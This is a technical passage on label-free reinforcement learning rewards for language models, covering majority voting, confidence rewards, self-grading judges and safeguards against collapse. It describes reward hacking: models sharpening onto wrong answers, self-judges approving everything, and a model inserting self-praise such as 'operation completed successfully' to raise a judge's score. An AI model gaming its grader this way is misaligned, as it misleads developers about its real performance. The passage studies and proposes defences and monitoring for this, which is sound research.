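Confidence rewards use the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token. Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability, so a model that is sure of the next token has low entropy there. Self-certainty measures how far the distribution is from a uniform one, which would give every token the same probability. For a response of $T$ tokens, the two rewards are

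$$r_{\text{entropy}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(\pi_t), \qquad r_{\text{certainty}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{KL}(U \,\|\, \pi_t)$$

where $\pi_t$ is the model's distribution at step $t$, $H$ is its entropy and $U$ is the uniform distribution. Simpler versions use only the probabilities of the tokens that the model actually wrote. None of these rewards depends on whether the answer is right, and a model that misreads "each" may be just as sure of 42 as it would be of 34.

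### Why training strengthens existing preferences

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) states the danger of majority voting as a proposition about model collapse. Let $y^*$ be the model's most probable answer to a problem. If training maximizes the majority-vote reward, the probability of $y^*$ converges to 1. If $y^*$ is wrong, the result is reward hacking.

The analysis makes three simplifying assumptions. The first is that every possible response has its own adjustable score, so training on one response affects the probabilities of the others only because they must all add up to 1. The second is that training moves in tiny steps without random noise, and the third is that the KL penalty is too weak to matter. Real training breaks the first two assumptions, since a network shares its parameters between problems and a few unlucky votes can change which answer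 wins when the vote is close.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out how fast the probability concentrates. Let $p$ be the current probability of the most common answer, and $\beta$ the weight of a KL penalty that keeps the model near its current version. If one round of training reached the best possible policy for that round's reward, the new probability $p'$ would satisfy

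$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Each round therefore multiplies the odds by the same factor. If that factor is 2, the odds of 42 over 34 go from 5:3 to 10:3, 20:3 and 40:3, and the probability of 42 rises from 62.5 to 93 percent in three rounds. An actual update goes only part of the way, but the proof assumes that it always covers at least some minimum fraction of the distance. The proof also assumes that the most common answer never changes.

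To check this, He and colleagues trained a model on each of four problems separately, with 1,024 attempts at every step. The most common answer to each problem initially made up 7 to 15 percent of the attempts. After 50 steps, that same answer made up at least 98.5 percent.

This process, called sharpening, can help a model that is usually wrong. If 30 percent of its attempts give the correct answer, 34, and the rest are scattered over many wrong answers, sharpening makes the model answer 34 every time. But if 40 percent of the attempts give 42, the model ends up giving that wrong answer every time. Across a set of problems, accuracy should approach the share of problems on which the most common answer is right.

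### Large early gains

Zuo and colleagues sampled 64 attempts at each problem for the vote and used 32 of them for GRPO. They trained and tested each model on the same questions.

| Model | AIME 2024, before and after | MATH-500, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9, 40.2 | 46.7, 83.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9, 24.0 | 55.8, 83.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6, 10.0 | 48.6, 63.7 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.8, 0 | 40.8, 51.0 |

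The first result is close to what sharpening predicts. Before training, a vote among Qwen2.5-Math-7B's attempts gave the right answer to 37 percent of the AIME problems, and after training, single attempts were right 40.2 percent of the time. But sharpening can't explain the result on another competition set, where a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score ended more than 20 points above its initial majority-vote score. The model's most common answers must have improved during training, which the theory for separate problems rules out.

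Zuo and colleagues offer another reason for the success, which is that a reward can be correct even when the vote is wrong. They call this a "lucky hit". For example, if the vote wrongly picks 42, an attempt that wrongly answers 30 still correctly gets a 0. The votes were right on only 37 percent of the AIME problems, but 92 percent of the individual rewards were correct.

The share of rewards that are correct overstates how useful the rewards are for training. If a model solves 12.9 percent of the problems, a checker that marked every attempt wrong would be correct about 87 percent of the time, but the model would learn nothing from it. When the vote is wrong, only wrong answers get a reward. Suppose two of eight attempts give the wrong answer 42 and the other six each give a different wrong answer. Then 42 wins the vote and six of the eight rewards are correct, but GRPO still gives both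 attempts that answered 42 an advantage of +1.73.

Part of the gain probably came from learning to finish a solution and present the answer properly. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 25.9 percent before training, and its responses averaged 2,339 tokens, with a maximum of 3,072. After training, it scored 71.2 percent and averaged 624 tokens. The gain on the hardest problems was much smaller, from 22.3 to 39.2 percent.

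Models that already follow instructions gain less. Zhang, Yao and colleagues trained instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models on separate practice problems. Majority voting raised the 3-billion-parameter model's MATH-500 score from 63.6 to 67.8 percent and the 7-billion-parameter model's from 76.4 to 78.2. GRPO with true labels reached 67.4 and 78.2, so majority voting worked as well as true labels, but both gains were small.

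Longer training can undo such gains. Shafayat and colleagues (2025) also trained models on their own majority votes. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) reports that they found the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, until in extreme cases the model gave the same answer to every problem. Such a model receives the maximum reward because its attempts always agree.

### Five rewards, one pattern

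He et al. compared five label-free rewards by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, majority voting matched or beat training with true labels on three competition tests. Then accuracy fell while the reward continued to rise. Accuracy also rose and then fell with the other rewards, but the models failed in different ways.

| Reward | What earns more reward | How training failed |
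|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Matching the most common answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Token distributions far from uniform | Slow decline |
| Probability | A high product of token probabilities | Answers became too short |
| Token-level entropy | Low entropy at each step | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log probability of the tokens written | Repetitive text |

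The short answers and the repetition follow from the formulas. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a response of 10 tokens has a total probability of 0.35 and one of 100 tokens has 0.00003, so multiplying the probabilities favours short responses. Averaging the log probabilities removes that incentive but favours predictable repetition. The 100-token response has an average log probability of −0.105, and adding 900 repetitive tokens, each with a probability of 0.999, raises it to −0.011.

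Training with either majority voting or self-certainty ran for one pass over the training problems, about 250 steps, without collapsing. Majority voting failed sooner with more attempts per problem. Training collapsed within 180 steps with 32 attempts and within 220 with 16, but lasted the full pass with eight or fewer. He et al. attribute this to the stronger signal from a larger vote. Reusing each batch for many small updates caused collapse within 20 steps. Training still collapsed after about 1,000 steps when they combined the most stable settings.

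The number of training problems mattered even more. Each run in the next experiment had 600 steps with 32 problems per step. Training on 32 or 128 different problems stayed stable, while training on 512 or more ended in reward hacking. The results for 32 and 512 problems held across three random seeds.

One likely reason is that training on a small set stops by itself. With 32 problems, the model sees each one 600 times and soon gives the same answer on every attempt, so it has nothing more to learn. With 512 problems, it sees each one only about 38 times, so its answers disagree for longer and updates keep changing the model. He et al. measured about twice as much drift from the starting model with 512 problems as with 32.

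Training on small sets was safe even when the votes were wrong. The researchers picked 32 problems on which the model strongly favoured a wrong answer. After 100 steps, the votes were still wrong on all 32, but scores on two other competition tests had improved. Learning those wrong answers can't have caused the improvement, so the model must have learned something more general, such as how to complete a solution or to commit to its preferred answer.

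### How collapse spreads between problems

Sharpening alone can make a model certain of its wrong answers, but it doesn't explain why the model would give the same answer to every problem. In October 2026, Ding proposed that this happens because training on one problem changes the parameters the model uses to answer the others.

Consider $N$ problems, each with two possible answers, "yes" and "no". Let $z_i$ be the log-odds that the model answers "yes" to problem $i$. In Ding's simplified model, $z_i$ depends partly on a parameter used only for that problem and partly on a parameter that shifts all the problems the same way. The shared parameter stands for anything in a real model that favours one answer everywhere, such as a preference for short answers or a particular number. Majority-vote training then changes $z_i$ at the rate

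$$\dot z_i = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $\lambda$ is the strength of the shared influence, and $\langle F\rangle$ is the average of $F$ over all problems. With three attempts per vote, $F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$, where $p$ is the probability of "yes", so $F$ pushes each problem toward its more common answer. Only one $N$th of the training affects a given problem's own parameter, while all of it affects the shared parameter.

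If the model says "yes" with a probability of 0.6 on half the problems and 0.4 on the other half, the training pushes from the two halves cancel. If chance raises these probabilities to 0.62 and 0.42, the pushes become +0.057 and −0.039, and the shared parameter moves further toward "yes". When the model is more confident, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a similar rise to 0.91 and 0.11 produces pushes of +0.067 and −0.076, which move the parameter back toward "no". A shared bias therefore grows only while enough problems are undecided. With three attempts, a problem is undecided if its probability of "yes" is between about 0.21 and 0.79.

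Collapse depends on a race. Each problem has to become confident before the shared bias overwhelms it, and this takes longer when there are more problems. Ding estimates the critical number of problems as

$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \ln\left[F^*/F(a)\right]}$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the initial random imbalance, $F^*$ is the largest value of $F$, and $F(a)$ is its value at the model's starting confidence $a$. In simulations, making $\lambda$ eight times as large reduced the critical number from 5,750 to 60. Above the critical number, the reward rose to almost 1 while accuracy fell from 80 to 50 percent. Models that started outside the undecided range never collapsed, even with much longer training.

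Ding then trained small Transformers, the type of network behind language models, to decide whether the first three of six digits have a larger sum than the last three. One version, whose design cancelled any shift that applied equally to all inputs, never collapsed in 168 runs. After Ding added a strong shared influence back, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is good evidence that a shared direction can cause collapse, at least in small networks.

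Sharing parameters can also protect a model from collapse. When training on one problem makes the model more confident in its existing answers to other problems, including those with the opposite answer, the problems leave the undecided range sooner. In the simulations, a strong enough effect prevented collapse with as many as 32,768 problems. But it protects wrong answers as well as right ones, and in one of the Transformers it fell from 0.42 to 0.07, relative to each problem's own learning, within one pass through the data.

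Preventing the networks from giving every problem the same answer didn't preserve accuracy either. Ding added a reward for keeping "yes" and "no" balanced across problems. When this reward had a large enough weight, none of 24 runs collapsed to a single answer, but accuracy still fell to about chance because the networks learned an arbitrary rule that gave balanced answers.

The theory did not reliably predict which Transformer runs would collapse. Predictions based on measurements taken before training were right in 71 percent of cases, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 73 percent. One network that the theory classed as safe collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding tested no pretrained language models, so the shared direction is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation for He and colleagues' results.

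### Where label-free rewards are usable

The safest use of agreement as a reward is a short run that adapts a model to a small, fixed set of questions. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the 40 problems of AMC23 without labels. Its accuracy rose and then stayed stable, and it also improved on AIME 2024. Training with the same method collapsed on a large training set.

Whether training collapses also depends on the starting model. With majority voting on the large set, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, but a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning kept more than 80 percent of its rewards correct throughout. High average accuracy helps, but majority voting more directly requires the right answer to be the most common one on most problems. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) therefore proposes rewarding an answer only when agreement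 is strong. This would exclude the five-to-three vote for 42, but not a mistake the model makes every time.

He and colleagues also used collapse to test which models are worth training. They recorded the step at which less than 1 percent of the rewards were correct, which happens when nearly all attempts agree on wrong answers. Across seven models, those that collapsed later tended to gain more from ordinary training with labels. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than training all seven models with labels. But the collapse steps fell into two clusters, 14 to 22 and 112 to 195, so much of the correlation may come from the difference between the two groups of models. The test also requires an answer key to check whether rewards are correct, although the researchers describe it as label-free.

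A developer also can't use the reward to decide when to stop a long run, because it keeps rising after accuracy has peaked. That decision needs at least a small set of labelled problems, even if training never uses the labels as a reward.

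## What keeps a self-grading model from inflating its marks?

Developers can use a small set of true labels to detect when a self-grading run has gone wrong. They can also build labels, fixed rules or outside checks into the training itself, so that the model gains less from grading itself generously. The Soft-SVeRL experiments by Dash and colleagues are the most detailed test of such safeguards.

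### Grading with a checklist

Suppose a user asks for exactly three bullet points about Paris, without the word "travel". Instead of giving one verdict on the whole response, the judge in Soft-SVeRL answers a yes-or-no question about each requirement. If $v_k$ is 1 when the judge finds requirement $k$ met and 0 otherwise, the score for $K$ requirements is

$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k$$

A response that meets two of the three requirements scores 2/3, so the model can learn from partial success. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that RLVR is the special case in which the checklist has only one item and a program can check it. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the checklists for Soft-SVeRL before training began, usually with five to eight questions each.

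Averaging several verdicts also makes the reward less noisy. If the judge's errors on different questions are independent, the variance of the average over $K$ questions is at most $1/(4K)$. With six questions, the standard deviation is at most about 0.20, compared with up to 0.50 for a single overall verdict. Correlated errors reduce this benefit, and averaging does not correct a judge that approves everything.

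Checklists helped a weaker judge more than a stronger one. When the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS judged the responses, training with checklists raised the IFEval score to 84.2 percent, compared with 80.8 percent for training with overall verdicts. With the 120-billion-parameter version as judge, overall verdicts did slightly better, at 85.6 percent against 85.0. A 7-billion-parameter model judging itself is a weak judge too, so it should benefit from a checklist.

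A checklist alone didn't prevent always-yes collapse. The self-grading model eventually marked nearly every requirement as met, and its IFEval score fell by 19 points. If every response got full marks, the advantages would be zero, and learning would stop without lowering the score. The marks must therefore have favoured worse responses before they became identical.

### Four safeguards

The first safeguard reduces the noise in single verdicts. The model answers each question several times, and a requirement counts as met only if at least 75 percent of the answers are "Yes", which means all three out of three or at least six out of eight. If the model answers "Yes" 90 percent of the time, the requirement passes with a probability of 73 percent under three votes and 96 percent under eight. The extra votes help if the requirement is met, but if the model has a blind spot and answers "Yes" just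 as often when it isn't, eight votes make a false pass more likely than three do.

Labelled examples address the blind spots. Each pairs a prompt, a response and one requirement with the correct verdict. The model judges these examples and gets a reward when its verdict matches the label. This training, called grounded self-verification, runs alongside the self-graded training on responses.

A fixed set of examples grows less like the model's current output over time, so the method also replays recent responses, which the model labels by voting. A requirement with at least 75 percent "Yes" votes becomes a positive example, one with at most 37.5 percent becomes a negative example, and training skips the rest. With three votes, a positive label needs three "Yes" votes but a negative one needs only two "No" votes, so the labels are biased towards rejection. However, a mistake that the model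 makes consistently still becomes a training label, just as a popular wrong answer does under majority voting.

The last safeguard is a penalty on approvals. When a response fails at least one requirement, the penalty makes the model less likely to say "Yes" on each requirement that received a "Yes" vote, even if the response met it. Suppose a prompt asks for three bullet points about Paris that avoid the word "travel". If a response has three bullet points about Paris but uses "travel", the penalty discourages the two correct "Yes" verdicts. A heavy penalty could therefore teach the model to reject good work.

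The full training objective combines these parts:

$$J = J_{\text{solve}} + \lambda_v J_{\text{verify}} - \lambda_p J_{\text{approve}}$$

Here $J_{\text{solve}}$ is the self-graded reward for responses, $J_{\text{verify}}$ is the reward for correct verdicts on labelled and replayed examples, and $J_{\text{approve}}$ is the rate of "Yes" verdicts on the failed responses.

These safeguards have to work before the model starts approving everything, because its own votes determine which responses count as failed. Once it approves everything, no response fails, the penalty disappears and every replayed example gets a positive label. Only the original labelled examples would still include cases where "Yes" is wrong, and under GRPO even those give no training signal if all eight verdicts on an example are "Yes".

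### How well they worked

| Training | Steps | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.9 |
| Self-grading without safeguards | 400 | 55.1 |
| Labelled examples, three votes, penalty weight 0.5 | 100 | 74.8 |
| Penalty weight reduced to 0.1 | 100 | 75.6 |
| Replayed responses added | 100 | 76.3 |
| Eight votes instead of three | 100 | 77.0 |
| Frozen copy of the starting model as judge | 200 | 73.8 |
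| GPT-OSS-20B as judge | 200 | 82.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B as judge | 500 | 84.2 |
| Rule-based checker | 500 | 88.9 |

The best self-grading run gained 3.1 points, while a run graded by a frozen copy of the starting model gained nothing in twice as many steps, so the trained judge was probably more useful than the original. The gain is still modest compared with the 8.5 points gained by step 200 with an external 20-billion-parameter judge, though the different run lengths make this comparison rough. The individual safeguards are also hard to rank because each change in the table made a difference of less than one point on a test with only 541 prompts.

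The length of the runs matters even more for judging whether the safeguards prevent collapse. The unprotected model had 400 steps in which to collapse, while the protected ones had only 100. The results show that self-grading with safeguards can help for a while, but a longer run could still collapse. Dash and colleagues list longer training as future work.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from self-grading. Every protected run included labelled examples, and Chen and colleagues found that training on verdicts alone can make a model better at solving problems. Practice at judging whether a response avoids a forbidden word may similarly teach a model to avoid the word. A run with the labelled examples but no self-graded reward would show how much self-grading adds. If that run also reached 77 percent, the self-graded reward would have added nothing.

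The checklists supplied outside information too. With checklists written by the starting model instead of DeepSeek-R1, training with GPT-OSS-20B as judge reached only 75.1 percent after 200 steps, compared with 82.4 percent. A model that writes its own checklists could also inflate its marks by choosing easy requirements. To guard against this, *EvoRubric* (2026) uses a frozen copy of the starting model to screen each requirement for errors, redundancy and unsupported demands, much like the meta-verifier for proofs. It also favours requirements that distinguish between the current responses, so a requirement that every response meets loses its value.

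### True answers for one prompt in a hundred

Rentschler and Roberts tried two remedies for the late collapse in their self-grading runs on GSM8K. They first averaged the rewards from four judges: the current model and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed because the model had found empty patterns of reasoning that most of the judges approved.

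The other remedy, which worked, was to show the judge the true answer for a small share of the training prompts before asking whether the solution was correct. Accuracy stayed stable throughout the longer run when the judge saw true answers for 10 percent of the prompts, and it declined only slightly with 1 percent, which was fewer than a hundred of the GSM8K problems.

Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the true answers anchor the judge's standard of correctness. But their update applies only to the solution and never directly trains the verdict. Another possible explanation is the size of the rewards. Suppose that late in training, a judge without the true answer gives one solution a 99 percent probability of "Yes" and another 95 percent. The rewards are the logarithms of these probabilities, −0.01 and −0.05, so they differ by 0.04. A judge that sees the answer might give a correct solution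 99 percent and a wrong one 0.1 percent, which makes the rewards −0.01 and −6.9. That difference is about 170 times as large.

The algorithm subtracts each group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so large reward differences produce large updates. One prompt with a true answer could therefore outweigh a hundred without one. Standard GRPO would rescale the differences in both kinds of group to the same size, so having true answers for 1 percent of prompts might not be enough. Repeating the experiment with the division would test this explanation. The result also comes from one small model on easy problems.

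### Checks that can only reject

Some checks give reliable evidence of failure but weak evidence of success. A program that fails a test has a bug, but one that passes a few tests may still be wrong. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) proposed NOPO, a method that makes rejected responses less likely and never directly rewards approved ones. If a self-judge came to approve everything, training would stall for lack of rejections instead of reinforcing the answers it had approved.

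For each rejected response $y$ to a problem $x$, the method uses a loss that depends on how likely the response is now compared with a reference model:

$$L = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + e^{\beta\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The push against a response weakens once that response is much less likely than under the reference model. NOPO also multiplies the loss by the share of attempts at a problem that the check didn't reject. If the check rejects two of eight attempts, the weight is 0.75. If it rejects all eight, the weight is 0, because making every attempt less likely would give the model no useful direction.

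Xu and colleagues measured how one-sided a model's own judgment is by having Qwen3 models look for errors in their solutions to olympiad problems.

| Model | Rejected solutions that were wrong | Accepted solutions that were wrong | Wrong solutions that it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95.8% | 46.3% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.4% | 44.4% | 8.8% |

The rejections were very reliable but rare. In a group of 16 attempts, the 4-billion-parameter model would reject about one on average. Judging from the figures, about half of its solutions were wrong, and filtering out the rejected ones raised the share of correct solutions by only about 3 percentage points.

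There were too few rejections to learn much from. The table below gives the share of problems that Qwen3-4B solved at least once in 16 attempts.

| Test | Source of the rejections | Before training | GRPO | NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | A few public test cases | 41.2 | 43.8 | 50.5 |
| ZebraLogic puzzles | Format and basic constraints | 71.3 | 74.4 | 79.4 |
| OlympiadBench | The model's own judgment | 73.8 | 74.4 | 75.3 |

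NOPO's lead over GRPO was smallest when the model judged its own attempts, and with Qwen3-8B NOPO fell slightly behind (76.5 against 77.0). Using 16 attempts also favours NOPO. With a single attempt on CodeContests, Qwen3-4B solved 26.9 percent of the problems after NOPO and 37.2 percent after GRPO. So NOPO mainly preserves a variety of approaches, which helps only if the judge can pick out the right attempt.

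### Rules as an anchor

Many tasks have some parts that a program can check and others that need judgment. In the Paris example, a program can count the bullet points and search for "travel", but only a reader can tell whether each point is about Paris. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a checklist format in which each item that a program can check comes with a target and a small program that compares the response with it. A model judges only the remaining items. The model that writes the checklist can use only the checking programs meant for that type of task, so it can't assign one that doesn't suit the task.

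*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a model to simulate the environments in which agents work, for example by predicting what a terminal will print after a command. A language-model judge rated each prediction from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as factual accuracy and consistency. The mean rating was multiplied by 5 to give a reward between 5 and 25. For some of the data, a program also checked the prediction and gave either 0 or 25. The Qwen team combined the judge's reward and the program's at a ratio of 9 to 1.

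The judge was not the model in training, but the model still learned to exploit it by inserting self-praise, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", into the predicted output. In response, the team used the program's verdict, which praise can't affect, as an anchor. They also instructed the judge to require an exact match wherever the output should be predictable, so praise there didn't raise the score. Finally, the system passed the judge only the predicted output, not the model's reasoning.

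The anchor alone may be fairly weak. If the 9-to-1 ratio applies to each prediction's score, failing the program's check loses 2.5 points out of 25, while raising the judge's mean rating by one point adds 4.5, so self-praise that raised the mean by more than 0.56 would outweigh a failed check. The stricter instructions and the filtering probably matter a lot, because they reduce how much self-praise can raise the score.

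### How Kimi combines self-critique with checkable tasks

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, used self-judgment at a much larger scale. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes training with checkable rewards for mathematics, logic and programming, and with the model's own judgments for subjective tasks such as creative writing. The model writes several responses, then acts as a critic and ranks them by comparing pairs against written criteria. Ranking removes one route to inflation, because a critic that becomes more lenient toward every response leaves the order unchanged. The critic can still favour a persuasive but empty style.

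Moonshot first taught the model to judge by fine-tuning it on preference data, then kept updating this critic during reinforcement learning with the model's recent responses to checkable prompts. The method therefore combines grounded self-verification on checkable tasks with self-grading on the others. It assumes that practice at judging mathematics and code makes the critic a better judge of essays, which is plausible for factual errors and gaps in reasoning, but less so for style or tact. Researchers could measure how much the updates help by freezing a copy of the critic partway through training, then comparing the frozen and updated versions with human judgments of creative writing.

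Some of Kimi's criteria target reward hacking. A response must not begin by praising the user or the question, or explain why it is a good response. The second rule would penalize the kind of self-justification that appeared in Rentschler and Roberts's collapsed runs. For instructions that need a model's judgment, Moonshot added a separate check for responses that falsely claim to have followed them.

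As the report acknowledges, these criteria discourage disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong" and favour clear, decisive answers, so the model may sound more certain than it should. This is awkward for self-verification, where developers want the model to express doubt about its answers.

The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar division of labour. Tasks with checkable solutions, including many agent tasks, get a rule-based reward. Model-based graders then supplement the verified result by assessing finer qualities, such as whether a response has the right amount of detail or a generated document looks good. Moonshot used several sets of grading criteria so that the model couldn't adapt to just one. For some synthetic visual puzzles, the older Kimi K2 served as the judge.

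### Warning signs during training

The most direct sign that a model is starting to approve every answer is a rising approval rate on responses known to be wrong. A developer can keep a few hundred wrong responses out of training and have the current model judge them at regular intervals. With 200 wrong responses and an approval rate of 30 percent, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so a rise of 10 points would stand out. The set should also include correct responses, because otherwise a judge that starts rejecting everything would look accurate.

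*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) describes how to test a checklist item before training, and the same method can be used to build such a set. The person who wrote the item edits a response so that the correct verdict changes, then checks that the judge's verdict changes too. If the item forbids the word "travel", for example, adding that word to a good response about Paris produces a failure that differs from the original in only one respect. The set also needs mistakes that the model actually made.

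Another sign is a reward that rises while accuracy on held-out problems stays flat or falls. This gap shows that something is wrong, but it doesn't distinguish a kinder judge from more convincing wrong answers. Two further measurements can separate them:

| Wrong answers to grade | Judge | What a rising approval rate suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed set from before training | The current model | The judge has become more lenient |
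| New ones from the current model | A frozen copy of the starting model | The answers have become more convincing |

Zhou's experiment used the second measurement.

Disagreement with an outside judge can also reveal drift on tasks with no answer key. The most useful number is the share of recent responses that the model passes and the outside judge rejects. If that share is stable, the outside judge may only be stricter, but if it grows, that suggests the model is exploiting its own leniency. Continued agreement is weaker evidence that the grading is sound, because the judges may be making the same mistake, as most of Rentschler and Roberts's four judges did.

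Adding one of these signs to the reward, for example by penalizing disagreement with the outside judge, could help, but it would also train the model to satisfy that judge, so the measurement would no longer be an independent warning. At least one labelled set and one outside judge should therefore stay out of training.
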